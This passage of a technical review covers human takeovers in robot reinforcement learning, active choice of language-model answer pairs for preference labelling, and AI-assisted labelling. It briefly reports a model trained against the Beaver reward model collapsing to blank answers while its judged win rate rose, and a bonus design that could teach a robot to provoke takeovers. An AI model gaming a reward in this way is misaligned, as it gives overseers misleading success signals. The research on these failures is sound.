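The person first operates the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising on its own. When the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it cannot recover from, the person takes over with a SpaceMouse, a kind of 3D joystick.

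The program keeps one store of demonstrations and takeovers and another of everything that happens in training, including the takeovers. It draws half of each training batch from each store, so a few minutes of human control can have a large influence. From these batches it learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the return after taking action a in state s:

target for Q(s, a) = reward + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The method is off-policy, meaning the calculation is valid whoever chose action a. The robot can therefore learn how good a person's action was without having to copy it. Because the discount factor γ makes a later success worth less, the robot also learns to work faster than its teacher.

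The robots succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each of 12 tasks and subtasks, such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Training took one to two and a half hours, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six. Robots trained by imitation learning with at least about as much human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and their successful attempts took 9.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 for the robots trained by reinforcement learning.

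The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. Early takeovers were long, and later ones corrected single mistakes. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently.

Takeovers were essential for the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never completed the dashboard task. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping an object in a pan, a movement too quick for anyone to correct. Luo and colleagues recommend brief, specific corrections, because the robot comes to overestimate how good its situation is if people repeatedly guide it all the way to success.

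### Automating the rescue

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that most human effort in this kind of training goes into helping robots that are in no danger but are making no progress. The system, an addition to HIL-SERL, detects when a robot is in this state and steers it back to a promising position.

It recognises progress using a value function trained on recordings of the task. In a successful recording, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed one it is 0 throughout. On new recordings of insertion tasks, the predicted value averaged 0.53 for successes and 0.09 for failures. During training, a vision-language model predicts what the robot's next action will lead to and how valuable that situation will be.

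A single low value is a poor reason to step in, because robots often lose a little ground while making contact or adjusting their grip. The system therefore looks at the last eight steps. If V is the current value, the score is

R = (1 − V) · sum over i = 0 to 7 of 0.9^i · (0.005 − gain in value i steps ago)

A network learns to predict this score, and the system takes over when it is zero or higher. The score is in that range when the value's recent gain averages no more than 0.005 per step, with the latest steps counting most. If the value has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps, R is about 0.02 and the system takes over. If the value rose by 0.02 in each of seven steps and then fell by 0.02, R is negative and the robot continues.

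The system also needs a goal for the recovery. Its memory holds pairs of situations from earlier recordings, 120 for most tasks. Each pair contains a situation and a much better one that followed a few steps later. The system finds the pair whose first situation most resembles the present one and makes the second its goal. A recovery policy, trained by copying the recorded movements between such situations, then moves the arm towards this goal in bursts of eight steps. The robot learns from the recovery as it would from a human takeover.

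On five tasks with a real robot arm, a person controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL alone. Deng and colleagues report this as a 57% reduction, which refers to steps under human control, not the number of takeovers. Success rose seven percentage points, from 81% to 88%, which they report as a relative improvement of 8.6%. That is seven more successes in 100 test attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rival system that predicted outright failures instead of stalls needed human control for 24.6% of steps and succeeded 77% of the time.

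Stall detection accounts for only part of the system's performance. When the researchers removed the memory, the system detected stalls just as accurately, but success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85% and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1% of steps.

These figures do not include the work that went into the earlier recordings. For inserting a memory card, the researchers chose the 120 pairs from more than 40,000 candidates. Someone also has to watch the robot, because one that is moving quickly towards an accident may not look stalled. Deng and colleagues still rely on people for rare or unsafe failures.

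### Learning when to hand back control

UniIntervene's detector and recovery policy stay the same throughout training, while the robot gets better. Help that prevents endless failures in the first few minutes can later deprive the robot of practice. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, therefore have the system learn during training who should control the arm. It chooses between three controllers:

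- the policy that is being trained
- a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path
- CodePolicy, a program that plans a sequence of movements, grasps and pauses from the estimated positions of the objects

Each controller runs for a short stretch, and then the system chooses again. The system learns Q-values for the three choices from the task reward, minus small penalties for using either kind of help and for long stretches.

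If the help works well from the start, the system might never detect that the robot has improved. So it periodically makes the robot work unaided for a set number of steps and compares its progress with a demonstration. The system lengthens these unaided periods after several good results in a row and shortens them if the robot strays too far from the demonstrated path.

The table combines the results of the two studies, each averaged over five tasks. Three of the tasks were much the same in both studies, and the other two differed. The AutoSERL system automates recovery using a single demonstration.

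| Study | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| June 2026 | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| October 2026 | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| October 2026 | AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| October 2026 | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With the new system, people controlled the arm for about 28 seconds per hour of training. UniIntervene again needed far less human control than HIL-SERL, but it no longer succeeded more often.

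The share of steps under human control is an unstable measure, even within HIL-SERL's own figures. For wiping a whiteboard, it was 30.5% in June and 63.1% in October, although both studies used the same model of arm and the success rate was 85% in both. The share probably depends a good deal on how readily the operator steps in.

In the October study, someone or something other than the policy still controlled the robots for 56% of training steps, and nearly all of this help was automated. The help declined as the robots improved. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

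Much of the help came from knowledge built into CodePolicy. Without that program or human corrections, the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested, the same result as with no help at all. Without the path-following controller, it still succeeded about half the time. The 0.8% doesn't include the work of preparing CodePolicy for each task.

### When people step in, and when a robot should ask

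UniIntervene steps in when the robot stops making progress. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined whether people do the same. Eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots supervised HIL-SERL training on three simulated tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers scored every situation and action using value estimates from a good policy they had trained separately for each task.

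Before people took over, the value had levelled off or fallen, but the robot's action at the moment of takeover was about as good as at other times. A rule that predicts a takeover after too little recent progress correctly predicted 61% of the takeover steps in new data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action.

This tendency does not reliably predict when people are in control, since they were in control on only 17.5% of the steps that the progress rule flagged. Part of the explanation for the result may be that the participants' job was to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

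Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they did with four human teachers. A simulated teacher that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking. Simulated teachers that stepped in at random or in response to single bad actions produced different rankings, so a researcher using them could have picked the wrong method.

A robot can use the same signal to decide when to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, which asks when performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again, and it has a fixed limit on the total number of questions. SPARQ was tested on only one simulated task, picking up a cube, with a program as the teacher.

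| When the robot asks | Success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |

SPARQ matched constant asking with half the questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task's simplicity. The robot only had to choose a point on the table given the cube's position, so one moment to ask was about as useful as another. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, but the final results don't show that a stall is a better time to ask than a random moment. The comparison with random asking is worth making because Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent did better by asking at random than by asking when it was unsure.

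### How good the corrections are

DAgger treats the expert's action as correct. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, however, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% (close to chance) to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The researchers also estimated how much longer each action made the rest of the task. Where the best action would lead to the goal in 20 steps, the average correction would take about 63 steps and the average demonstration action about 38. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had been at the start.

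Some of these corrections may deserve higher scores. The scores come from one trained policy per task, but there can be several good ways to do a task. If the policy grasps an object from the left, a person who grasps it from the right may get a low score for a sensible action. Even so, switching between strategies in the middle of an attempt can make it harder for a robot that copies every correction to learn.

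Takeovers are harder still with humanoid robots, where an operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's whole body and both hands. According to *ROVE* (2026), even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hand back while they get used to the robot's position. HG-DAgger copies these movements too, so the robot learned to hesitate, and it did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone. A method that favours actions that led to progress did much better. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread into a toaster.

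### Treating corrections as hints

If corrections are only somewhat better than the robot's own actions, they are more useful as suggestions about what to try. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions a person took during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to explore those actions, but the task reward still determines what it finally learns.

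A bonus like this can easily backfire. Suppose b is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and a takeover lasts 20 steps. An ordinary Q-value also counts future rewards, so the action just before the takeover would be credited with up to 1.8 in bonuses, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. But that action is part of what got the robot into trouble, and the robot would learn to provoke takeovers. Q-OIL avoids this by learning two Q-values:

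target for Q_task(s, a) = reward + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

target for Q_opt(s, a) = reward + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy chooses actions using Q_opt, with b set to 0 for the robot's own actions. Both targets use Q_task to estimate future returns, so the bonus affects only the value of the action that received it. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer. In simulation, performance stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single Q-value got worse as the bonus increased.

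The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pre-trained two-armed robot, and compared it with a method that learned from the same kinds of feedback but without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the comparison method never succeeded. Q-OIL poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the other method. With Q-OIL, people controlled 18.1% of training steps instead of 25.2% on the first task, and 10.7% instead of 23.8% on the second. The tests were small, with 30 attempts per method on one task and 10 on the other. When a simulated teacher gave perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly and plain imitation was competitive, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on people being imperfect teachers.

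Other researchers use a takeover as a comparison that requires no extra question, since the person has rejected the robot's action in favour of their own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use it to correct a problem with credit. When a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, ordinary Q-learning also gives credit to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Their method, PACT, looks for the stretch before the takeover in which progress went backwards and lowers the targets there by up to

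A = max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

Both Q-values refer to the moment of the takeover. If the robot's action has a value of 0.6 and the person's has 0.5, the reduction is at most 0.1 and is largest for the last steps of the stretch. If the person's action has the higher value, there is no reduction. PACT also moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

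On five real tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL. Human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3% of steps, and training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. But PACT assumes that the person is always right. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the person's action was no better than the robot's in 30% to 48% of corrections. In those cases, Q-values that conflict with the person's correction may be right.

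Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, make the influence of each correction depend on how it compares with what the robot would do now:

weight = exp(Q_person) / (exp(Q_person) + exp(Q_robot))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q-values in place of rewards. The weight is one half when the two actions seem equally good, and it falls as the robot's action comes to seem better than the person's. A network learns these weights and also keeps them low in situations where nobody has intervened. In a bell-pressing task, the robot succeeded every time with this method and 76% of the time with a constant weight of one half.

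Without help, the trained robot succeeded in 70% of attempts at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. On the sandbag task, Mo and colleagues also tried cruder corrections, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger but not towards the goal. The success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a rival method that imitates corrections fell from 66% to 30%.

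## Choosing which language-model answers to have compared

If a language model writes sixteen answers to a prompt, they form 120 possible pairs, and a person may have time to compare only one. At Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues had a program pick the pair on which its reward models disagreed most, and they kept updating the language model as the comparisons came in. This method matched the results of 200,000 ordinary comparisons with fewer than 20,000. A month later, in April 2026, Oh, Lee and colleagues reported in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that another way of selecting pairs had no consistent advantage over picking them at random. The two studies differ in how they selected pairs, what they compared their selection methods with, and how they trained the model.

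### Learning while the labels come in

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-weight Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions using examples, but not comparisons. They used each of their 200,000 training prompts, on topics such as writing, coding and maths, for one comparison, which limited each run to 200,000 labels.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human choices. It picked each winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers used a reward model much larger than the model trained on its choices, because real people's preferences may also be too complex for the trained model to capture fully.

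They measured success by the win rate, which is the teacher's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. A model no better than the original scores 50%. They compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Model that writes the answers | Models change after | Pair the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original | All the labels | Random |
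| Periodic | The latest retrained one | Every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current one | Every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen |
| Online with active selection | The current one | Every 64 labels | The pair with the most disagreement |

In offline training, the teacher sees only answers from the original model, so the reward model learns little about the better answers the language model writes later. Periodic training reduces this problem, but it retrains both models from their starting points each time, which takes a lot of computation if done often. The online procedure adjusts the existing models a little after each batch.

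In each online round, the language model writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the teacher compares two answers per prompt. The reward model learns from these comparisons. The language model then trains on the pairs the teacher saw and on the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each prompt. Finally, it trains on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's ratings, so each label also influences how the model answers prompts that the teacher has not judged.

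Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. When the language model trains on answer Y paired with answer Y′, the signal is

signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes the model more likely to write Y, and a negative one makes it less likely. The researchers call ε, a small positive number added to each signal, an "affirmative nudge". Suppose the reward model gives Y a 73% chance of winning. Without ε, the signals are +0.23 for Y and −0.23 for Y′. With ε at 0.02, they become +0.25 and −0.21, so the model is pushed slightly more towards good answers than away from bad ones. The researchers also tried lowering the learning rate and going back to a version saved before the decline, but both led to lower win rates than the nudge did.

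### Finding a pair worth asking about

To choose pairs, the program needs to estimate where its reward model might be wrong. Asghari and colleagues did this by adding an ensemble of 100 small networks, which increased the total number of weights by well under 5%. Each network has one part with fixed random weights and another part that learns from the labels. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ at first. Training removes these differences mainly for answers similar to those the teacher has already judged, so their predictions still differ for unfamiliar ones.

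For every pair of answers, each ensemble member predicts the probability that the first will win, and the program picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The 2017 Atari and robot experiments used the same idea with only three networks, with mixed results.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The teacher's choice in the second pair shows which answer they consider correct, while a choice in the first would show at most a preference about wording.

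### How much the selection contributes

The win-rate curves show that online updating and active selection both contributed to the tenfold saving. Periodic and plain online training improved on offline training but did not match active selection, according to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the research in the newsletter The Weekly Salt.

The gap between the two online curves isolates the effect of selection fairly well, since both procedures update the models in the same way. The active version's reward model also has a larger final layer, but enlarging that layer made no difference when the researchers tried it in the other procedures. The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of fresher answers, the nudge and the extra training on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Asghari and colleagues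 report the saving in labels only for the complete method.

An earlier experiment isolates the effect of selection better because its language model never changed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), a small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 answers to each prompt. A reward model learned from comparisons of these answers, and the finished system gave whichever of 100 new answers the reward model scored highest. The teacher was again simulated, this time with a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro.

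The most successful selection rule was double Thompson sampling. The program draws one of ten reward models at random and takes the answer that this model rates highest. It keeps drawing models until one rates a different answer highest, and the teacher compares the two answers. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best. This rule needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. The best rule that used a single reward model, with no estimate of uncertainty, needed far more queries than this.

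For one prompt, the teacher preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes scored the wrong answer higher, but its uncertainty range always included the right one, and its predictions eventually became correct. The single reward model also came to score the wrong answer higher, and it still did after 40,000 queries.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later used. It did very well at first but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* explains that the variance rule can use queries to refine the estimated reward of an answer already known to be poor. This may matter less in the 2026 experiment, where the language model improves during training and probably writes fewer poor answers. But that experiment does not include double Thompson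 sampling, which may still be the better rule.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that a million actively chosen labels would be worth a billion offline ones. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ for each procedure. The fitted curve passes 50% when the number of labels equals a. Each doubling of the number of labels multiplies the share of comparisons the model loses by 2^(−b), so losses shrink faster when b is larger.

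Let m be the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate as n actively chosen ones. Setting the two win rates equal gives

(m/a_offline)^(−b_offline) = (n/a_active)^(−b_active)

Solving for m and dividing by n gives the gain:

gain = m/n = constant · n^(k − 1), where k = b_active/b_offline

If the exponents were equal, k would be 1 and the gain would stay the same however many labels there were. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, it has to increase 100-fold while the number of labels increases 50-fold:

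k − 1 = ln(100)/ln(50) ≈ 1.18

The exponent for active selection must therefore be about 2.2 times the offline one. The table shows the gains this implies.

| Actively chosen labels | Gain | Equivalent offline labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 50,000 | 29 | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | 66 | 6.6 million |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

Only the first row is based on a direct comparison. At that point the offline run had used all 200,000 prompts, so every larger gain depends on extrapolating the offline curve. The last row assumes five times as many labels as the largest possible active run and 5,000 times as many as the largest offline run. At one minute per comparison, people would need almost 17 million hours to provide a billion labels, so nobody is likely to test the projection directly.

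The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiment, all the curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If the active curve levelled off too, the later labels would add little.

A very large gain can also be a sign that the baseline improves very slowly. Suppose b is 0.1 for offline training and 0.22 for active selection. Halving the share of lost comparisons then takes 1,024 times as many labels offline but only about 23 times as many with active selection. Asghari and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard methods improved little when given much more preference data. A user who already trains online would save less by adding active selection than the comparison with offline training suggests.

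### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. How far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy serves as an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β · ln(probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the reference model)

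The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each type of task. AI judges provided the labels and measured the win rate. The active method first selected the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the model's answers were least probable on average. It then chose the answer pairs from these prompts that had the largest difference in implicit reward. The baseline drew pairs at random from the current model's answers.

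The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests of general ability.

| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
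| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection had the higher win rate in every test. Active selection helped most clearly when Gemma-2B learned to give harmless answers. Some models trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability, while those trained on selected pairs did not. The standard deviation in the Beaver test was 15.9 points, about what would result if one run in three collapsed and the others were unaffected. With so few runs, it is hard to tell how much of the protection was luck. On the instruction task, models also collapsed under active selection.

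Each cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. Saving labels could justify the extra computing time if each label required an hour of an expert's time, but active selection did not consistently save labels.

### Why the two studies disagree

The baselines explain part of the difference. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is relative to offline training on the original model's answers. Oh and colleagues' baseline used random pairs of answers from the current model, so it already had one of the main advantages of online training. The closest comparison in Asghari and colleagues' study is between the two online curves, and the gap between them reflects only part of the tenfold saving.

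The selection rules also use nearly opposite criteria. The DeepMind program selects pairs on which its reward models disagree. Oh and colleagues' method selects pairs for which a single model already predicts a strong preference, so many of the comparisons may only confirm that prediction. A single model also gives no indication of whether the prediction is well founded. In the 2024 experiment, the rule without uncertainty estimates was much less efficient than double Thompson sampling. Selecting prompts by entropy may have made matters worse by reducing the variety of prompts. Oh and colleagues sum entropy over the whole answer, which favours prompts that lead to long answers.

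Looking for large differences can work, however. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined uncertainty estimates with a preference for pairs that have a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier research had found such pairs useful for fine-tuning. The resulting data led to comparable or better models with as little as one-sixth as many annotations. The comparison was with fixed ways of collecting data, so it does not contradict the finding that random pairs from an up-to-date model are hard to beat.

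The training methods also use labels differently. A separate reward model can apply what it learns from one label to thousands of answers that nobody has compared, whereas in Oh and colleagues' set-up the language model trains only on the labelled pairs. An informative label may therefore help more when there is a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly, without a reward model, they improved somewhat on offline training but could not match their online method.

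DPO can still benefit from exploration. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus to the training objective, instead of picking pairs from answers the language model has already written. The bonus encourages the model to write kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly. The method did better than strong online baselines on several benchmarks.

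The number of labels may matter too. In the 2024 experiment, the advantage of active selection grew with the number of queries, and Oh and colleagues used far fewer examples than the DeepMind team had available. Model size is a less likely explanation because the largest model Oh and colleagues used had seven billion weights and the DeepMind model had nine billion. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. Testing the disagreement rule in Oh and colleagues' set-up, with and then without a reward model, would show whether the rule or the training method matters more.

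### What an optimal rule would ask

Some prompts can teach the model very little whichever pair the program picks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure how much the predicted winning probability varies across pairs of answers to the same prompt. They proved that

size of the DPO update ≤ C · (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on the model and the length of the answers. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the largest possible update is ten times smaller. A prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers, so comparing them changes the model little. On UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and rated answers, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance worked better than training on all of them. But the calculation requires a reward model that already exists, and someone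 or something had to provide the labels for that model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, asked which pairs a program should choose if it has to predict the winner of every pair in a given set. They assume that the difference in reward between two answers is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair, the program keeps an estimate of this difference and a margin of error, and it picks the pair with the highest

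remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

If the estimate is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the true difference lies between 1 and 5, so it is already clear which answer is better. The remaining uncertainty is −1. If the estimate is 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.4, either answer could be better, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.3. The program therefore selects the second pair for comparison, although the estimate for the first is less precise.

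Zhao and Jun show how much this can save in an example with d unrelated pairs. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. Finding the winner of a pair takes on the order of 1/(difference)² answers. A standard rule that tries to make all the estimates equally precise keeps asking about every pair until it has settled the hardest one, while the new rule drops each pair once its winner is clear. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels are

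standard rule: d/ε²

new rule: d + 1/ε²

With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

They also proved a bound for a more elaborate algorithm that plans its questions in rounds. The bound depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is. Apart from constants and logarithms, its main term is at most κ/8 times the lower bound for any method that always meets the accuracy requirement, where κ is the same factor as in Zhan and colleagues' bound for comparing trajectories. If the largest reward difference is 5, κ is about 150 and κ/8 is about 19. The full bound also has other terms, including one for an initial round of questions.

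In tests on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers, reward models trained on pairs chosen by the simpler rule predicted preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen in five other ways. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, and two AI judges rated the picks. The simpler rule did better on average than all five alternatives, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

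This kind of optimality depends on treating every pair as equally important. In the example with 200 labels, the program uses half of them on a pair whose answers differ in reward by only 0.1, so picking the worse one would do little harm. It may also use many labels to rank two poor answers, the same weakness that Dwaracherla and colleagues found in the variance rule. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should be able to rank all the answers, not just find the best one. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

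### Sharing the labelling with an AI

Another way to save human labels is to have an AI provide the easy ones. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model label the questions it seems able to answer correctly and sends the others to a more reliable judge. The model answers each question eight times. *COACT* treats an answer with the most common result as better and an answer with the least common result as worse. It normally keeps this label if at least about half of the answers agree.

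The judge checks 300 labels per round. Some are for the questions on which the model's answers agreed least. Others are meant to catch mistakes the model makes consistently. These are for questions on which its answers agreed, but whose internal representations in the model differ from those of questions it is known to have answered correctly. By the last round of training for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, 83% to 87% of the labels in this second group were wrong, so checking only the questions with the least agreement would have missed many errors. The program also has the model write new questions similar to those it has mastered.

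Xu and colleagues support the mixture with a theorem. Let N_J be the number of correct labels from the judge, N_S the number of labels from the model itself, and e the share of the model's labels that are wrong. Then

shortfall with the judge's labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_S · (1 − 2e)²/N_J)

Here the shortfall is how far the trained model falls below the best possible one. With 300 labels from the judge and 3,000 from the model, the ratio is at least 2.1 if 20% of the model's labels are wrong, but only 1.2 if 40% are. The theorem assumes random errors, so it does not cover a model that keeps making the same mistake.

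After four rounds, or 1,200 checked labels, the new method had raised the Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems from 23.5% to 43.6%. Choosing questions for the judge at random, without using the model's own labels, raised it to 34.6%, and the best other selection method raised it to 39.4%. Across two models and three sets of questions, the new method finished between 0.3 and 4.8 percentage points ahead of the next best. At first it helped little on hard maths problems that the Llama model could rarely solve, probably because the model's own labels were too unreliable.

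Although Xu and colleagues describe the method as collaboration between people and AI, the judge in their main experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. GPT-5 did about as well without the answers, and the researchers concluded that strong language models can replace human labellers. Their evidence comes from maths and science questions with a single correct answer, so it doesn't show whether an AI can replace people in judging what people prefer.

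Oh and colleagues' experiments show how training can fail with a poor judge. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from Beaver, a reward model designed for safety. Its average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. After 300 training steps, 15 of 16 sampled answers were blank, so a person who read a few of them would have noticed the problem.

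## Comparing the human effort that different schemes need

Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 comparisons of language-model answers, which would take one person up to 333 hours at one minute per comparison. The person who watched Pong for Saunders and colleagues judged about 20,000 frames in about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame. Ranking feedback schemes by number of queries would hide this difference in human effort.

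### The eight cases in one table

The times below assume that comparing two video clips takes 4 seconds and comparing two written answers takes one minute. The formulas use the same symbols as before, and the first two leave out constants and logarithms.

| Study | What the teacher does | Unit | Count or bound | Human time | Teacher | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Picks the better of two clips | Comparisons | 700 per robot task, about 5,500 per Atari game | About 47 minutes per robot task, about 6 hours per game (the researchers reported roughly 5) | People | Performance, measured |
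| Kong and Yang | Calls an action good or bad | Labels | H · dim_R²/Δ² | Unknown | Assumed in a theorem | Performance, guaranteed |
| Saunders and colleagues | Blocks dangerous actions | Frames watched | About 20,000 in Pong | About 4.4 hours | A person | Safety, measured |
| Plaut and colleagues | Shows what to do on request | Requests | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Unknown | Assumed in a theorem | Safety and performance, guaranteed |
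| Amin and colleagues | Judges every policy and corrects bad ones | Corrections | 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε) | Unknown, and grows with every task | Assumed in a theorem | Performance, guaranteed |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Picks the better of two clips | Comparisons | 200 to 2,500 per new task, after 1.5 million on earlier tasks | 13 minutes to 2.8 hours, plus 1,670 hours if people label the earlier tasks | Mostly a program | Performance, measured |
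| Deng and colleagues | Takes control of a robot arm | Share of steps | 14.6% | About 9 minutes per hour of training, plus watching | A person | Performance, measured |
| Asghari and colleagues | Picks the better of two written answers | Comparisons | Fewer than 20,000 | Up to 333 hours | A program | Performance, measured |

Blocking catastrophes in Pong took about 29 times as many queries as teaching a simulated robot through comparisons, but less than six times as long. The comparisons conveyed the robot's whole goal but did nothing to prevent harm during training, whereas blocking prevented harm while the Pong agent learned its goal from the game's score. An agent that has no score to learn from and can also cause harm would need both kinds of feedback.

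Even the same kind of question can take different amounts of time to answer. Hejna and Sadigh's main participant needed about 10 seconds per comparison, including waiting for the agents to train. At that rate, answering all the comparisons in their budgets for new tasks would take between 33 minutes and 7 hours.

### Where conversion fails

The three theorems don't specify how long an answer takes, and multiplying their bounds by a guessed time per answer would be misleading. In one of Kong and Yang's simulations, about 150 labels were enough where the formula gives 20,000, so a time estimate based on the formula would be more than 100 times too long. Amin and colleagues' formula includes all its constants but leaves out the work of judging every policy.

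In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, or from about 21 to 9 minutes per hour of training. This saves working time only if the person can do something else between takeovers or watch several robots at once.

### Simulated teachers with human faults

A program supplied all the answers in Asghari and colleagues' experiment and most of those in Hejna and Sadigh's. Many simulated teachers always pick the clip with the higher true reward, which no person does. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore built a benchmark with five less perfect teachers, each with a single departure from this ideal:

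- The random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close pairs wrong.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the choice is.
- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if both clips are poor.
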